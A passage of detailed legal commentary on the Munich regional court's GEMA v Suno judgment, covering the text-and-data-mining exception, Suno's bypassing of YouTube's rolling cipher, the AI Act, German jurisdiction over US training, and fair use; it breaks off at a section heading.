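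The chamber based its decision on the copy's purpose and mentioned permanence only in passing, when it discussed the analogy. GEMA had argued that the exception can never justify a permanent copy, and both PPC Land and Morrison Foerster describe the copy in the model as permanent when they summarise this ground. Because purpose was decisive, replacing a model every month would not help a developer if each model contained songs that served no analysis.

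### Free streaming did not make the download lawful

According to the German legislative materials and the directive's recitals, access to a work is lawful if, for example, the work is freely available on the internet or the user has a licence. Anyone can listen to "Forever Young" on YouTube without paying or breaking any rule, so Suno seems at first to meet the condition of lawful access.

The chamber distinguished listening from downloading. Suno had unlawfully obtained what the chamber calls "access to downloading" by bypassing the cipher. The exception does not apply to works obtained by unlawfully overcoming such a barrier.

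To show that the barrier had legal force, the chamber relied on section 95a of the Copyright Act, which protects effective technical measures against circumvention. Citing a Hamburg appeal ruling of November 2024, it classified the rolling cipher as such a measure. Suno objected that a measure it had bypassed could not be effective. The judges replied that if a measure had to be impossible to bypass to count as effective, the law would have no reason to forbid bypassing it.

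This answers the objection about effectiveness, but not the harder objection that the cipher may have controlled only copying, not access. Section 95a protects both kinds of measure, while the test in section 44b is only whether the work was lawfully accessible. Suno had drawn this distinction in its arguments on American law, where it called the cipher a mere copy control. If that description is right, the cipher could fall under section 95a and access to the songs could still be lawful.

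This reading has some merit. The exception exists to permit copying that the rightholder has not authorised. If every technical obstacle to copying made access unlawful, a platform could block the exception without declaring a reservation. But rightholders may already exclude mining by a simple declaration, and it would be odd if a company had to obey that declaration but could ignore a working technical barrier. The chamber's approach also fits what YouTube offers, which is a stream. Still, the chamber gives little explanation for the step from "may listen" to "may not access for download", and this entire ground depends on it.

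Suno bypassed the cipher while collecting its data for training in the United States. The chamber assessed this under a German provision only to decide whether a German exception covered a copy on German servers. Its order does not separately ban bypassing the cipher.

The lawful-access ground applies more widely than the one about purpose in one respect. Section 44b requires lawful access to the work for any kind of copy, so this ground would also have ruled out the exception for Suno's training files if German law had governed them. A company that trains in Germany on music ripped from YouTube would therefore face this objection even if its model memorised nothing, unlike a company that trains on files it has bought or licensed.

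### Had anyone reserved the rights?

The chamber did not rule on reservations because it had already found that the exception did not apply. The judgment only records the parties' arguments on them, GEMA's in paragraphs 48 to 50 and Suno's in paragraphs 66, 91 and 92. These arguments still matter because reservations could decide a case in which a developer had lawful access and its model kept only patterns.

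GEMA reserved the text-and-data-mining rights to its whole repertoire in a notice on its website's *Impressum*, the page where German websites identify their operator. Suno said the notice was not machine-readable and was in the wrong place. A program collecting audio from YouTube does not need to visit GEMA's website, and the notice was not attached to any particular song.

GEMA also argued that YouTube had reserved the rights in three ways. YouTube's robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should not visit, barred crawlers. Its terms of use banned scraping, the automated extraction of content. GEMA said the rolling cipher itself amounted to a machine-readable reservation.

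Suno disputed the facts and the law. It submitted screenshots to show that neither the six songs' pages nor any other part of YouTube carried a reservation of rights by the rightholders or GEMA. It said the robots.txt file GEMA cited did not contain the command "Disallow: /file_download" until at least June 2025. Suno also said it had finished collecting the songs in the first half of 2024, so if both dates are right, the command was added about a year too late to affect the downloads.

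The parties also disputed who could make a reservation. Suno argued that YouTube held only non-exclusive licences and could not reserve rights that belonged to others. GEMA replied that its tariff terms obliged licensees to declare the reservation. Suno answered that the tariff in question, VR-OD 15, covered only audiovisual live streams and linear streams, which do not include videos that users can start whenever they like.

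The timing of GEMA's own authority is also a problem. GEMA derived its power to reserve the rights from its general contracts with composers and from the supplementary agreements about AI. But the composers signed the supplementary agreements only after the period in which Suno says it collected the songs. Although those agreements let GEMA sue over past infringements, they could hardly have authorized a machine-readable notice in 2023. For that period, GEMA would probably have had to rely on the general contracts, and it was doubtful whether those applied to AI.

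In the LAION case, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that a reservation in ordinary language on a picture agency's website was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021. If other courts follow this approach, the effect of GEMA's notice and YouTube's terms of use would depend on what software could reliably interpret in 2023 and 2024. The directive's recitals mention a website's terms and conditions as one possible place for a reservation, which supports GEMA on where a reservation may appear but does not settle what form it must take.

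Each side argued that the other bore the burden of proof. GEMA said that Suno had to prove the absence of a reservation, or at the very least disclose where it got each work, who had published it there and whether that source carried a reservation. Suno said that GEMA had to prove that each song had a machine-readable reservation at the time of the download. German courts usually require each side to prove the facts on which its own legal position depends, and Suno was the side invoking an exception. But it is difficult to prove that no valid reservation existed anywhere, while a rightholder can easily produce its own. A workable solution might be for the developer to disclose its sources and the rightholder then to point to the reservation. The chamber also left open who bears the burden of proof.

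### The argument from the AI Act

Suno also relied on the EU's AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting reservations under the DSM Directive. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, following a template from the EU's AI Office.

Suno argued that these duties defined the scope of the mining exception, and that a provider that had published the summary had done everything copyright law required and needed no licence for the works it used. It reasoned that the duties would make sense only if providers could sell models in the EU without having licensed all their training material and output. It also pointed out that the template has a section for data crawled and scraped from the internet.

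The chamber noted that Article 53 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025, after the infringements. It still had to answer the argument on its merits because an injunction also governs future conduct. Article 53 refers to the DSM Directive and does not change its limits. A recital of the AI Act states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. The summary required by Article 53 is meant to help rightholders find out whether someone has used their works and enforce their rights. The judges said that if publishing the summary made the use lawful, rightholders would have no rights left to enforce.

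Suno also relied unsuccessfully on the code of practice that the Commission published to help providers meet these duties. The code's copyright chapter states that following the code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights".

Part of Suno's argument is sound. If the exception never covered training, AI providers would need permission whether or not a work's rightholder had made a reservation, and the duty in Article 53 to respect reservations would be pointless. Article 53 therefore supports the view that developers may use some unlicensed works, and the chamber held that they may do so when preparing training data. But it does not follow that a commercial model may contain works without a reservation. Article 53 also applies only to general-purpose models, and the chamber did not consider whether a generator that only makes music is one.

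### How much does the exception still cover?

The court wrote in paragraph 304 of its judgment that the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover training on copyrighted data if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. Suno had argued that such a result would unconstitutionally restrict a business model that EU and German law had approved.

The judges said that neither legal system recognises a business model in which a company may take other people's intellectual property for its own profit without paying. Lawyers who discuss a new exception for training always combine it with payment for authors. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business, but it also expressly protects intellectual property. Suno could also avoid the injunction by taking a licence.

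Suno also invoked its users' freedom of information and artistic freedom. The chamber replied that third parties' interests could play only an indirect role in a dispute between GEMA and Suno. Users would still have other music generators, because an order against Suno does not remove models that are licensed or infringe no copyright. The chamber thus assumed that non-infringing models can exist, which makes paragraph 304 less alarming.

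The paragraph can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a developer cannot use the exception to excuse the works that its model memorises, even if it had no technical way to prevent this. On the broad reading, a developer that cannot rule out memorisation may not train on any protected work without permission. The narrow reading fits the rest of the judgment better. The broad one would leave the exception with little use for generative AI, and it conflicts with the chamber's statements that the exception applies to training in principle and that developers may transfer patterns from protected works into parameters.

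The same chamber had earlier ruled against OpenAI in LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025). According to a headnote that editors added to that judgment, the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made during training. This sounds like a rule against training as such. In the Suno judgment, the chamber distinguished more carefully between information that a model extracts and works that remain in it. The OpenAI case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

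How useful the exception remains then depends on how much models memorise. Suno argued against memorisation by telling the court that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. If so, the great majority of training works leave no copy behind and raise no problem under the chamber's first ground. The chamber cited research suggesting that models memorise an item mainly when it appears many times in the training data. Removing duplicates may therefore reduce the risk, although famous songs exist in so many versions that a developer would struggle to find them all.

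A developer relying on the exception cannot be certain in advance that its model will not infringe. It may lawfully assemble its data and train on it, then discover from a user's output that the model contains a copy of a particular song. Under the chamber's reasoning, that copy infringed all along. The developer can reduce this risk, test for it or pay for a licence, but it cannot shift the risk to the songwriter.

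The result did not depend on any of the chamber's general statements about training. American law governed the training files, so the only copies that needed the exception were the memorised songs on the German servers. The chamber therefore did not need to say that the exception covers assembling training data, a statement that favours developers. It also did not need to decide what happens if memorisation is unavoidable, a point on which its view favours rightholders, and it made no finding on whether Suno could have avoided memorisation.

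### The European court has yet to decide

Any national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret a provision such as Article 4, but only a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so. The Munich chamber is a court of first instance, so it was free to decide the case without a referral, and it did. Not referring it was consistent with the chamber's view that the wording of the exception is clear, though the chamber acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about whether section 44b covers copies in a model. If the case reaches Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that court will find it harder to avoid a referral.

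A Hungarian court had already asked the CJEU whether the mining exception permits training AI on press articles. Its questions, sent on 3 April 2025, were the first the CJEU had received on generative AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. The case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, which retrieves press articles from the web in real time to answer questions about the news. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says that Google trained Gemini's language models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The court also asked whether such training infringes the publisher's reproduction right, and its other two questions concern the chatbot's answers.

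Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, three months after the Munich judgment. His opinion advises the judges but does not bind them. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) focused on the chatbot's answers, which Szpunar thinks may infringe publishers' rights. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the special right of press publishers covers only the "online use" of their publications, which does not include training. If the judges follow this advice, this case will not settle what the mining exception means.

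Szpunar discussed training anyway, in case they do not. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he takes the view that training a language model involves copying protected works, and he tests his interpretation of the exception against the three-step test. Under that test, copyright exceptions may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. He sees no such conflict or harm, which suggests that the exception covers ordinary training.

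That would not necessarily contradict the Munich ruling. The chamber also saw no harm to authors in copies that merely prepare an analysis, and objected only to works that remain in the model. Szpunar likewise treats the trained model separately from its training. It is less clear whether the three-step test would give the same result for a model like Suno's, which can return a recognisable hit song to anyone who enters its lyrics, because such a service competes much more directly with the original than one that has only learned how songs of that kind tend to sound.

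The opinion is also relevant to lawful access. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Szpunar considers that scraping an article from behind a paywall can infringe the publisher's rights. GEMA can cite this to support the general principle that a company may not break through a barrier to obtain a work. But a paywall keeps people from reading the article, whereas anyone can listen to a song protected by the rolling cipher, so the comparison does not settle whether bypassing a barrier that only prevents copying makes access unlawful.

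In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the economics behind the opinion, counting 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but according to Schrepel, no competition authority has found that they can. The Munich chamber made a related assumption when it told Suno to take a licence. That assumption is more plausible because GEMA negotiates for its whole membership, while Like Company negotiates for itself.

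As of mid-November 2026, judgment in *Like Company* was still pending. Szpunar also examined whether EU copyright law can protect authors against training that takes place outside the EU. GEMA had avoided that difficulty by suing over Suno's training under American law, but it then had to persuade a German court to apply that law.

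## Why could a Munich court rule on training in the United States?

Suno made its training copies in the United States, and GEMA claimed that they infringed the American copyright in the six songs. Suno argued that this part of the case had no connection with Germany and that a German court could not hear it. It did not contest the court's jurisdiction over the claims about the model, the generator and the outputs in Germany.

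A cross-border case raises three separate questions: which country's courts may hear the claim (jurisdiction), which country's law those courts apply (choice of law), and where the winner can make the loser comply (enforcement). The answers can differ, so a German court may decide a claim under American law and still depend on American courts to enforce its order in the United States.

LG München I based its jurisdiction over the training on a little-known provision for collecting societies. This is the most disputed step in this part of the judgment. The court's decision to then apply American law was fairly conventional.

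### How a rule about German towns reached America

Germany has no general statute on when its courts may hear claims against defendants from outside the EU, and the EU regulation on jurisdiction did not apply because Suno is not based in the EU. German courts therefore use their rules on local jurisdiction, which were originally meant to decide between, say, Munich and Hamburg. If such a rule points to a German court, judges infer that Germany also has international jurisdiction. This principle is called double functionality, and the Federal Court of Justice has applied it to the Code of Civil Procedure and to a provision of insurance law.

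Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows most tort claims to be brought where the defendant committed the tort. *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that a court relying on this rule would normally decide only on infringements in its own country. Section 32 could therefore support GEMA's claims about Germany but not its claim about training in the United States.

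Under section 131(1) of the Collecting Societies Act (*Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz*), a collecting society must sue either where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. Suno offers its generator throughout Germany, so GEMA could choose Munich. If different courts have jurisdiction under section 131(1) over several disputes with the same infringer, section 131(2) allows the society to bring all its claims in one of those courts.

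The chamber had jurisdiction over Suno's acts in Germany. Because the same company had done the training, the chamber held that section 131(2) allowed GEMA to bring both sets of claims in Munich. It did not matter that the training had taken place abroad, because under the principle of double functionality, rules on local jurisdiction also establish international jurisdiction.

Suno objected that section 131(2) lets a collecting society choose between courts only if German courts already have international jurisdiction over each claim. The chamber found no such condition in the wording. It accepted that at least one infringement must take place in Germany, but found that the wording does not require all of them to.

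The wording of section 131(2) helps GEMA less than this suggests, since that subsection applies only if "different courts" have jurisdiction under section 131(1). No German court had jurisdiction over the training under section 131(1), because Suno is not based in Germany and did not train its model there, and a German statute cannot give an American court jurisdiction.

*Muscles from Munich* (Lutzi, 2026) suggested a way around this problem. Tobias Lutzi, a scholar of the conflict of laws (the law of cross-border cases), published the post the day after the hearing, and the chamber cites it. He pointed out that training may have only one place of infringement, but that section 131(2) applies when several courts are competent for proceedings against the same infringer, so infringements in Germany could count. Users can generate songs in Munich, Hamburg and Cologne, so courts in all three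 cities could have jurisdiction over Suno's outputs. That would meet the condition and allow GEMA to bring "all claims" in Munich.

The answer then depends on the word "all", which could mean every claim that one of those German courts could have heard, or every claim against Suno anywhere in the world. The chamber's result requires the second meaning.

### The travelling promoter

The rule dates from a time when unlicensed concerts were the main concern. Courts in Berlin used to treat a collecting society's seat as the place of infringement whenever someone performed music without a licence. A promoter who had put on a dance in Freiburg could therefore be sued in Berlin. The 1962 explanatory notes to the original provision show that legislators considered this unfair to promoters and wanted societies to sue where the infringement had happened.

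This created a new difficulty for the societies. The notes mention a promoter who moves from place to place and infringes copyright in each. So that the society would not have to sue in every town, legislators allowed it to bring all its claims in one court. The Collecting Societies Act of 2016 adopted the provision with only an editorial change.

Suno argued that this history ruled out claims about acts that took place entirely abroad. The chamber, citing a 1969 Federal Court of Justice decision about a festival tent, replied that legislators had deliberately used general wording and had not confined the rule to travelling promoters. It also held that the infringements do not have to be connected, as long as the infringer is the same. *GEMA v Suno*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, describes the provision more narrowly, as extending to "related infringements abroad".

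The chamber's reply deals with who can be sued under the rule, but where they can be sued is the harder question. A promoter who plays unlicensed songs in Ulm, Augsburg and Nuremberg breaks the same law each time, and any of the three courts can apply it equally well, so moving the Ulm case to Augsburg only means a train journey for the promoter. Moving a case from the United States to Munich changes the language, the procedure and the means of obtaining evidence, and it puts the case before judges who must apply law they did not train in.

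Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), the most detailed criticism of the ruling on jurisdiction, makes a similar objection. The law firm says the rule was arguably meant only for local jurisdiction. It accepts that German courts often infer international jurisdiction from local rules, but says they have done so in cases with a strong connection to Germany.

The legislators' main aim also counts against the chamber's reading. They wanted infringers to face claims where they had acted, and Suno had trained its model in the United States. The provision compensated societies for losing their home court, but applying it abroad gives GEMA a court in its home country. *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* misses this tension because it wrongly says that section 131(1) allows a claim at the society's own seat, the venue that legislators had set out to remove.

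The chamber's argument from efficiency was stronger. It had already admitted the training claim partly to avoid a second trial, and it held that the public interest in efficient proceedings also applies in international cases.

The chamber added that collecting societies have a special position because German law regulates them closely. It cited Lutzi, who had been more critical of the international reading. He wrote that this reading would create "a clearly exorbitant forum actoris", an unusually far-reaching right for claimants to sue at home. But he thought the regulation of collecting societies might justify it, in particular their duty to grant licences on appropriate terms. The chamber adopted this justification but denied that the jurisdiction was excessive.

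*German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* attributes the rule to a German policy of protecting authors as the weaker party. Under German law, the author is always human and cannot assign the copyright itself, whereas American companies often own copyrights outright. The post compares the rule to a French provision that lets composers of film music enforce certain rights in French courts. The German policy may explain why German law favours a songwriter over a record company. It explains section 131 less well, because the legislators in 1962 were trying to protect the promoter from the collecting society.

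### Suno's objections from international law

Suno argued that the chamber's reading violated international law. The chamber replied by distinguishing a state's powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce judgments. Only enforcement is strictly limited to a state's own territory. To make rules or decide cases about events abroad, a state needs a genuine link to them. The chamber listed possible links, including effects within the state, harm to its citizens and a threat to its important legal interests.

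The chamber relied on the last of these, the protective principle, reasoning that section 131(2) helps societies enforce the rights of many people. This argument is weak. States typically invoke the protective principle against acts such as espionage or counterfeiting of their currency, and the chamber did not explain why American copyright in pop songs deserves the same treatment. Harm to German citizens would have been a more natural link.

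Suno also invoked the principle of the protecting country, under which the law of the country where someone claims protection governs the infringement. The chamber rightly answered that this principle determines which law applies, not which court may hear the case.

Suno also objected that courts should narrowly interpret exceptions to a defendant's right to be sued at home. The chamber found no such general principle in the rulings Suno cited. In its view, they only prevent a court with jurisdiction over torts from also deciding other kinds of claim, and all of GEMA's claims were in tort. This is too dismissive of one of those rulings, the Court of Justice's 1988 *Kalfelis* judgment, which does call for a narrow interpretation of such exceptions. But *Kalfelis* interpreted a European convention that did not apply to Suno, so it could support the objection only by analogy.

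Suno also cited a 1965 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, without success. The chamber said that the decision settled only whether a party can appeal on the ground that a court wrongly assumed international jurisdiction. The decision held that a party can, so Suno can raise the whole issue again on appeal.

### The fallback

The chamber added that the result would be the same even if section 131(2) required a sufficient connection with Germany. The Federal Court of Justice imposes this requirement under section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows claims against foreign defendants who own property in Germany. The chamber considered the connection sufficient because GEMA is based in Germany, most of the composers are German, and the infringements in the two countries are closely related.

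Freshfields finds this unconvincing. A claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction, and the composers' nationality should not matter because the rights in question are American. If nationality did matter, the chamber would have had to treat German and foreign composers differently.

The chamber's best argument is the close relationship between the infringements, which Freshfields does not discuss. The training in America produced the model that Suno stored and offered in Germany, and GEMA's evidence for both claims came from the same six outputs. An appeal court could keep the result but limit the rule by requiring such a relationship in every case.

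GEMA had also relied on section 23 directly, as a fallback to section 131. Suno replied that section 131 gives certain courts exclusive jurisdiction and so displaces section 23. The chamber did not have to decide whether it does. According to Lutzi, scholars have argued in other contexts that exclusive local jurisdiction should not automatically be exclusive internationally, because Germany could then not recognise foreign judgments on the same matters. If a higher court rejects the chamber's reading of section 131(2), section 23 could become GEMA's main argument, provided Suno has property in Germany.

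### Why American law applied

A song has a separate copyright in each country. The German copyright in "Forever Young" covers acts in Germany and the American one covers acts in the United States, so a copy that Suno made on an American server could not infringe the German right. The principle of the protecting country, in Article 8(1) of the Rome II regulation, reflects this by applying the law of the country for which protection is claimed, even if that country is outside the EU. Both sides accepted that American law governed the training, and Freshfields agrees, although it criticizes the jurisdiction ruling.

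The protecting country's law determines whether a right exists, what it covers, whether someone has infringed it and what remedies follow. Two other issues fell under German law even for the American claim. The first was whether the composers had transferred their rights to GEMA. Article 4(2) of the Rome I regulation on contracts applies the law of the country where the party with the main obligation is based. That party is GEMA, because it must exploit the rights.

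The second was how to weigh the evidence, since a court follows its own rules on this. The chamber therefore also used its finding that Suno's model had memorised the songs in its analysis of American law. An American court might have made different findings, since American procedure gives each side much wider access to the other's documents.

A German court must establish the content of foreign law on its own initiative, but it may choose how. The chamber rejected Suno's request for an expert and did its own research, using the statute, American case law and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. Lutzi had thought that the chamber might first accept jurisdiction and then order an expert opinion on American law. *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* notes that 31 of the judgment's 137 pages are on American law and credits the judges with a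 solid understanding of it. Freshfields thinks the lack of an independent expert may have weakened the analysis, particularly on fair use.

Some American criticism treats jurisdiction and choice of law as a single problem. *Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, argues that countries normally leave the legality of conduct to the courts of the place where it happened, as part of comity, the respect that courts show for other legal systems. The post appeared on the day of the ruling, before its author had the full text. It also cites the EU's own brief in *Abitron v Hetronic*, a trademark case before the US Supreme Court.

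The comparison is only partly apt. *Abitron* concerned whether American trademark law applied to sales abroad, whereas the Munich chamber judged American conduct by American law, not German copyright law. Comity is a stronger objection to the court's jurisdiction, because a foreign court of first instance decided how fair use applies to an American company's AI training before American courts had settled the question.

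### Who else can sue this way?

Only collecting societies can use section 131, as Freshfields and Bristows both stress. If Kristina Bach had sued over "Atemlos" herself, or a record company had sued over its recording of "Forever Young", a German court could have heard the claims about Germany under section 32. To sue over the training, they would have had to go to court in the United States or meet the conditions of section 23. A composer can still benefit indirectly from section 131 by transferring the relevant rights to GEMA. But a society can sue only over rights it manages, and GEMA does not manage record companies' rights in their recordings.

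On the chamber's reading, if an AI company infringes copyright even once in Germany, a collecting society could sue it in the same German court over training in any other country, and that country's law would apply. Lutzi had predicted that a ruling that the court had jurisdiction would encourage German societies to bring more claims against AI companies, even without a decision on the training itself.

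In TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz accepts that German courts have jurisdiction over outputs in Germany, but he does not expect the ruling on training in the United States to survive scrutiny. If a higher court agrees with him, GEMA would lose the training claim unless section 23 still allowed it. Its claims about the model, the generator and the outputs in Germany would be unaffected.

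## Why did fair use not protect the training?

American law governed the training copies, and Suno's main defence for making them was fair use. The chamber rejected that defence because the training had led to outputs in which the songs were recognisable, and it counted all four fair use factors against Suno.

LG München I had no doubt that training a music generator can be fair use if the generator produces new music. GEMA says the ruling confirms that AI providers need its licences even under American law, but the court's reasoning supports this only for songs that reappear in a generator's outputs.

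### How the judges worked out American law

Under section 293 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a court establishing foreign law must find out how foreign judges apply a statute as well as what the statute says. The US Copyright Act, for example, defines a work as "fixed" in a copy only if the author made or authorised that copy. Read literally, this definition would mean that a pirate copy is not a copy. American courts ignore the restriction in infringement cases, and the chamber did the same.

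The chamber discussed two American rulings on fair use and the training of generative AI, but the claimants had not shown infringing outputs in either case. German judges must interpret foreign law themselves where foreign courts have not yet answered a question, so the chamber had to decide what difference such outputs made.

The law firm Reed Smith, in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, considers it notable that a German civil court carried out a full fair use analysis without an outside expert. There was no precedent for an expert to supply, but one could have told the judges which points American courts treat as open questions of fact. That would have helped most with the rolling cipher.

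### Two American rulings in favour of AI developers

The federal court for the Northern District of California issued both rulings in June 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal courts issue first key rulings on fair use defense* describes them as the first substantive guidance on whether fair use protects the developers of generative AI.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for training on their books. The judge found that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use and spectacularly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. He stressed several times that the authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case".

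He took a much harsher view of the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded for a central library. Anyone who copies a book from a pirate site, he wrote, "has infringed already, full stop". Sullivan & Worcester's *Open Books, Narrow Rulings* explains that buying the same books later did not undo the infringement. Anthropic settled this part of the case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Munich judgment.

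*Kadrey v Meta* also concerned books, some of them from an illegal online library. The judge believed that training without permission would usually be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing works and leave people less reason to write. But he ruled for Meta because the authors had produced no evidence of such harm. Even prompts designed to extract training data had made Meta's model return no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books.

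Suno relied on both rulings. The chamber replied that GEMA had obtained recordings substantially similar to the six songs, using prompts that contained the lyrics and a style but no musical instructions. Substantial similarity is the American test for infringement, in which courts first compare the protected elements of the two works and then ask how an ordinary listener would respond. The chamber considered this test equivalent to the European test of recognisability, so it reused its earlier findings on the six outputs.

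### What was the purpose of the copying?

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the US Supreme Court held that a new purpose is not enough by itself. Courts must examine the specific use, weigh how much its purpose differs from the original's against its commercial nature, and ask whether the copying has a reason. A parody has one because it must borrow from the song it mocks.

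Suno said it had copied the songs to extract information about musical style and structure for a software product, not to give the public recordings to listen to. The chamber held that the objective purpose matters, not Suno's intent. People listen to "Forever Young" for enjoyment and can use Suno's version in the same way. The differences between the two added nothing significantly new.

American courts have accepted the small preview images in search engines as fair use. The chamber distinguished Suno's use because the previews direct people to the originals, while Suno's recordings can replace them. Suno's use was also commercial, because the company sells subscriptions and had obtained the songs without paying for them.

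Suno also argued that infringing outputs were extremely rare, if they occurred at all, and could not change the character of the training as a whole. The chamber replied that such outputs had occurred in this case and were the core of the dispute.

The chamber judged the use song by song, although Suno trained on millions of recordings in the same way and for the same purpose. Under this approach, two downloads made in the same minute can be treated differently in law because the model later memorises only one of the songs, which nobody can know when making the copies. An American court might well take a different view.

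Still, there is a good argument for the chamber's approach. American courts have excused the copying of entire books and computer programs because the public never saw a substitute for the original. If courts can excuse an earlier copy because of the eventual result, they should also be able to count that result against the copy.

### Creative works, copied in full

The second factor is the nature of the work. Fair use protects copying from factual works more readily than copying from creative ones, and songs are creative. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published, but the chamber held that publication does not help the copier. It only removes an additional obstacle, since fair use almost never covers unpublished works.

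Suno also cited the American Google Books ruling, which found it fair to scan millions of books for a search engine. The chamber rejected the comparison for the reason given in *Kadrey*. Google's search worked the same way whatever the books contained, but a generative model learns from the creative content itself. The outputs showed that Suno had taken such content from the six songs.

The third factor, the amount used, also went against Suno because it had copied the songs in full. American courts allow full copying where the copy stays inside a technical process and is necessary for a legitimate purpose. For instance, a company may copy a whole program to learn how to make its own software compatible. Google Books showed at most three excerpts per search, each about an eighth of a page. Its users could not piece together a substitute for the book, whereas Suno's users could get most of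 a song's melody.

The chamber also criticised Suno for not explaining why it needed these six songs in particular. No developer could pass this test, because a model trained on millions of recordings will work without any given one. According to the judgment, it was undisputed that training required complete recordings. In *Kadrey*, the judge accepted the copying of whole books as reasonably necessary because good material makes better models. The chamber's stronger point is that the music reached the public.

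### Can GEMA's own prompts count against Suno?

GEMA's staff and lawyers had produced all six outputs, so Suno argued that GEMA had authorised them and they could not infringe anything. The chamber replied that GEMA's claim under American law concerned the training copies, which Suno had undisputedly made, and that the outputs were only evidence about those copies. No court had ruled otherwise in the American decisions that Suno cited, and the court in *Concord v Anthropic* had expressly left the question open.

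The chamber added that an American court would in any case hold Suno responsible for the outputs, because Suno had chosen the training data and built the model. GEMA had entered up to 176 prompts for one song, but this did not matter because GEMA had not changed the wording to steer the result.

GEMA's recordings are good evidence of what the model can do, just as a test purchase shows that a shop sells counterfeit goods even if the customer is the trademark owner's lawyer. The judge in *Kadrey* also considered what the authors' own expert had extracted from Meta's model. He ruled against the authors because the expert had extracted so little, not because their side had asked the model for it.

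The recordings are much weaker evidence of what the public does with Suno. GEMA's lawyers did not generate "Rasputin" instead of buying or streaming it, so their version replaced no sale. The judge in *Bartz* specifically referred to infringing outputs "seen by users". Outputs prompted by a claimant can therefore show that training made the model able to return a song, which is relevant to the first three fair use factors. But they cannot settle the fourth, because they don't show how often this happens outside a lawsuit.

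Andres Guadamuz makes a similar objection on TechnoLlama. He considers the chamber's fair use argument well made, but thinks courts should be suspicious of prompts designed to produce infringement and should look at how people actually use these systems. He doubts that many people who want to hear "Rasputin" would use Suno.

### The effect on the market

The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. GEMA defined the market as the one for music that people play and listen to, with income from downloads, streaming, radio and television. It expressly left out the market for licensing songs as training data, so the chamber ignored Suno's lengthy arguments about that market.

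Suno had to prove that its use did not harm this market, because fair use is a defence. It tried to shift part of the burden to GEMA by relying on a German rule that sometimes requires the other side to disclose facts only it knows. GEMA would then have had to show that its income from the songs had fallen. The chamber held that the burden of proof follows the law governing the claim, in this case US law, which contained no such duty to disclose.

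Suno denied that the outputs were similar to the songs and argued that getting them had taken many attempts. On the second point, the chamber said that with 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, the effect is considerable even if only one prompt in four, or one in 176, returns a song substantially similar to the original.

But a visitor who asks for a new song about their cat does not compete with "Atemlos". The number of matches depends on how many people enter the original lyrics:

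matches = visitors × share who enter the lyrics × prompts per person × share of prompts that match

The chamber gave figures for the first and last of these. If each person who enters the lyrics does so once, the results are:

| Share of visitors who enter the original lyrics | Matches at 1 in 4 | Matches at 1 in 176 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 552,500 | 12,557 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,525 | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 553 | 13 |
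| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 1 |

The effect could therefore be large or negligible, and the judgment contains no figure to show which. It also does not show how many of the visitors were in the United States, although the copyright in question was American.

The match rates are uncertain too. GEMA submitted one recording per song and said it had picked the clearest example and that the others also infringed. If the others did infringe, the true rates are higher than the chamber assumed. If they were not similar enough, the "one in 176" for "Atemlos" means that many attempts produced only one match.

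The chamber had some evidence that people enter existing lyrics, including forum posts and YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, but this does not show how common the practice is. Guadamuz suspects that many AI covers come from users who upload the original recording, in which case the covers do not depend on what the model has memorised. The chamber mentioned an investor in Suno who had posted that she now did most of her music listening on Suno. But she may have been listening to new songs, which would be a different kind of harm.

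Two legal rules make up for much of what is missing, so the chamber's conclusion is easier to defend than its arithmetic. First, the Supreme Court asks what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so a court can look beyond the copies made so far. Second, any remaining doubt counted against Suno, because it could find out what its users type much more easily than GEMA could.

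*The GEMA v Suno verdict dropped today*, on the website Musicologize, points out that the first and fourth factors both depend on the finding of memorisation. If an appeal court rejected that finding, Suno could argue that its training was transformative and that any similarity came from the prompt. It would still have to explain why its recordings follow the melodies so closely.

### Did Suno break American law by bypassing the cipher?

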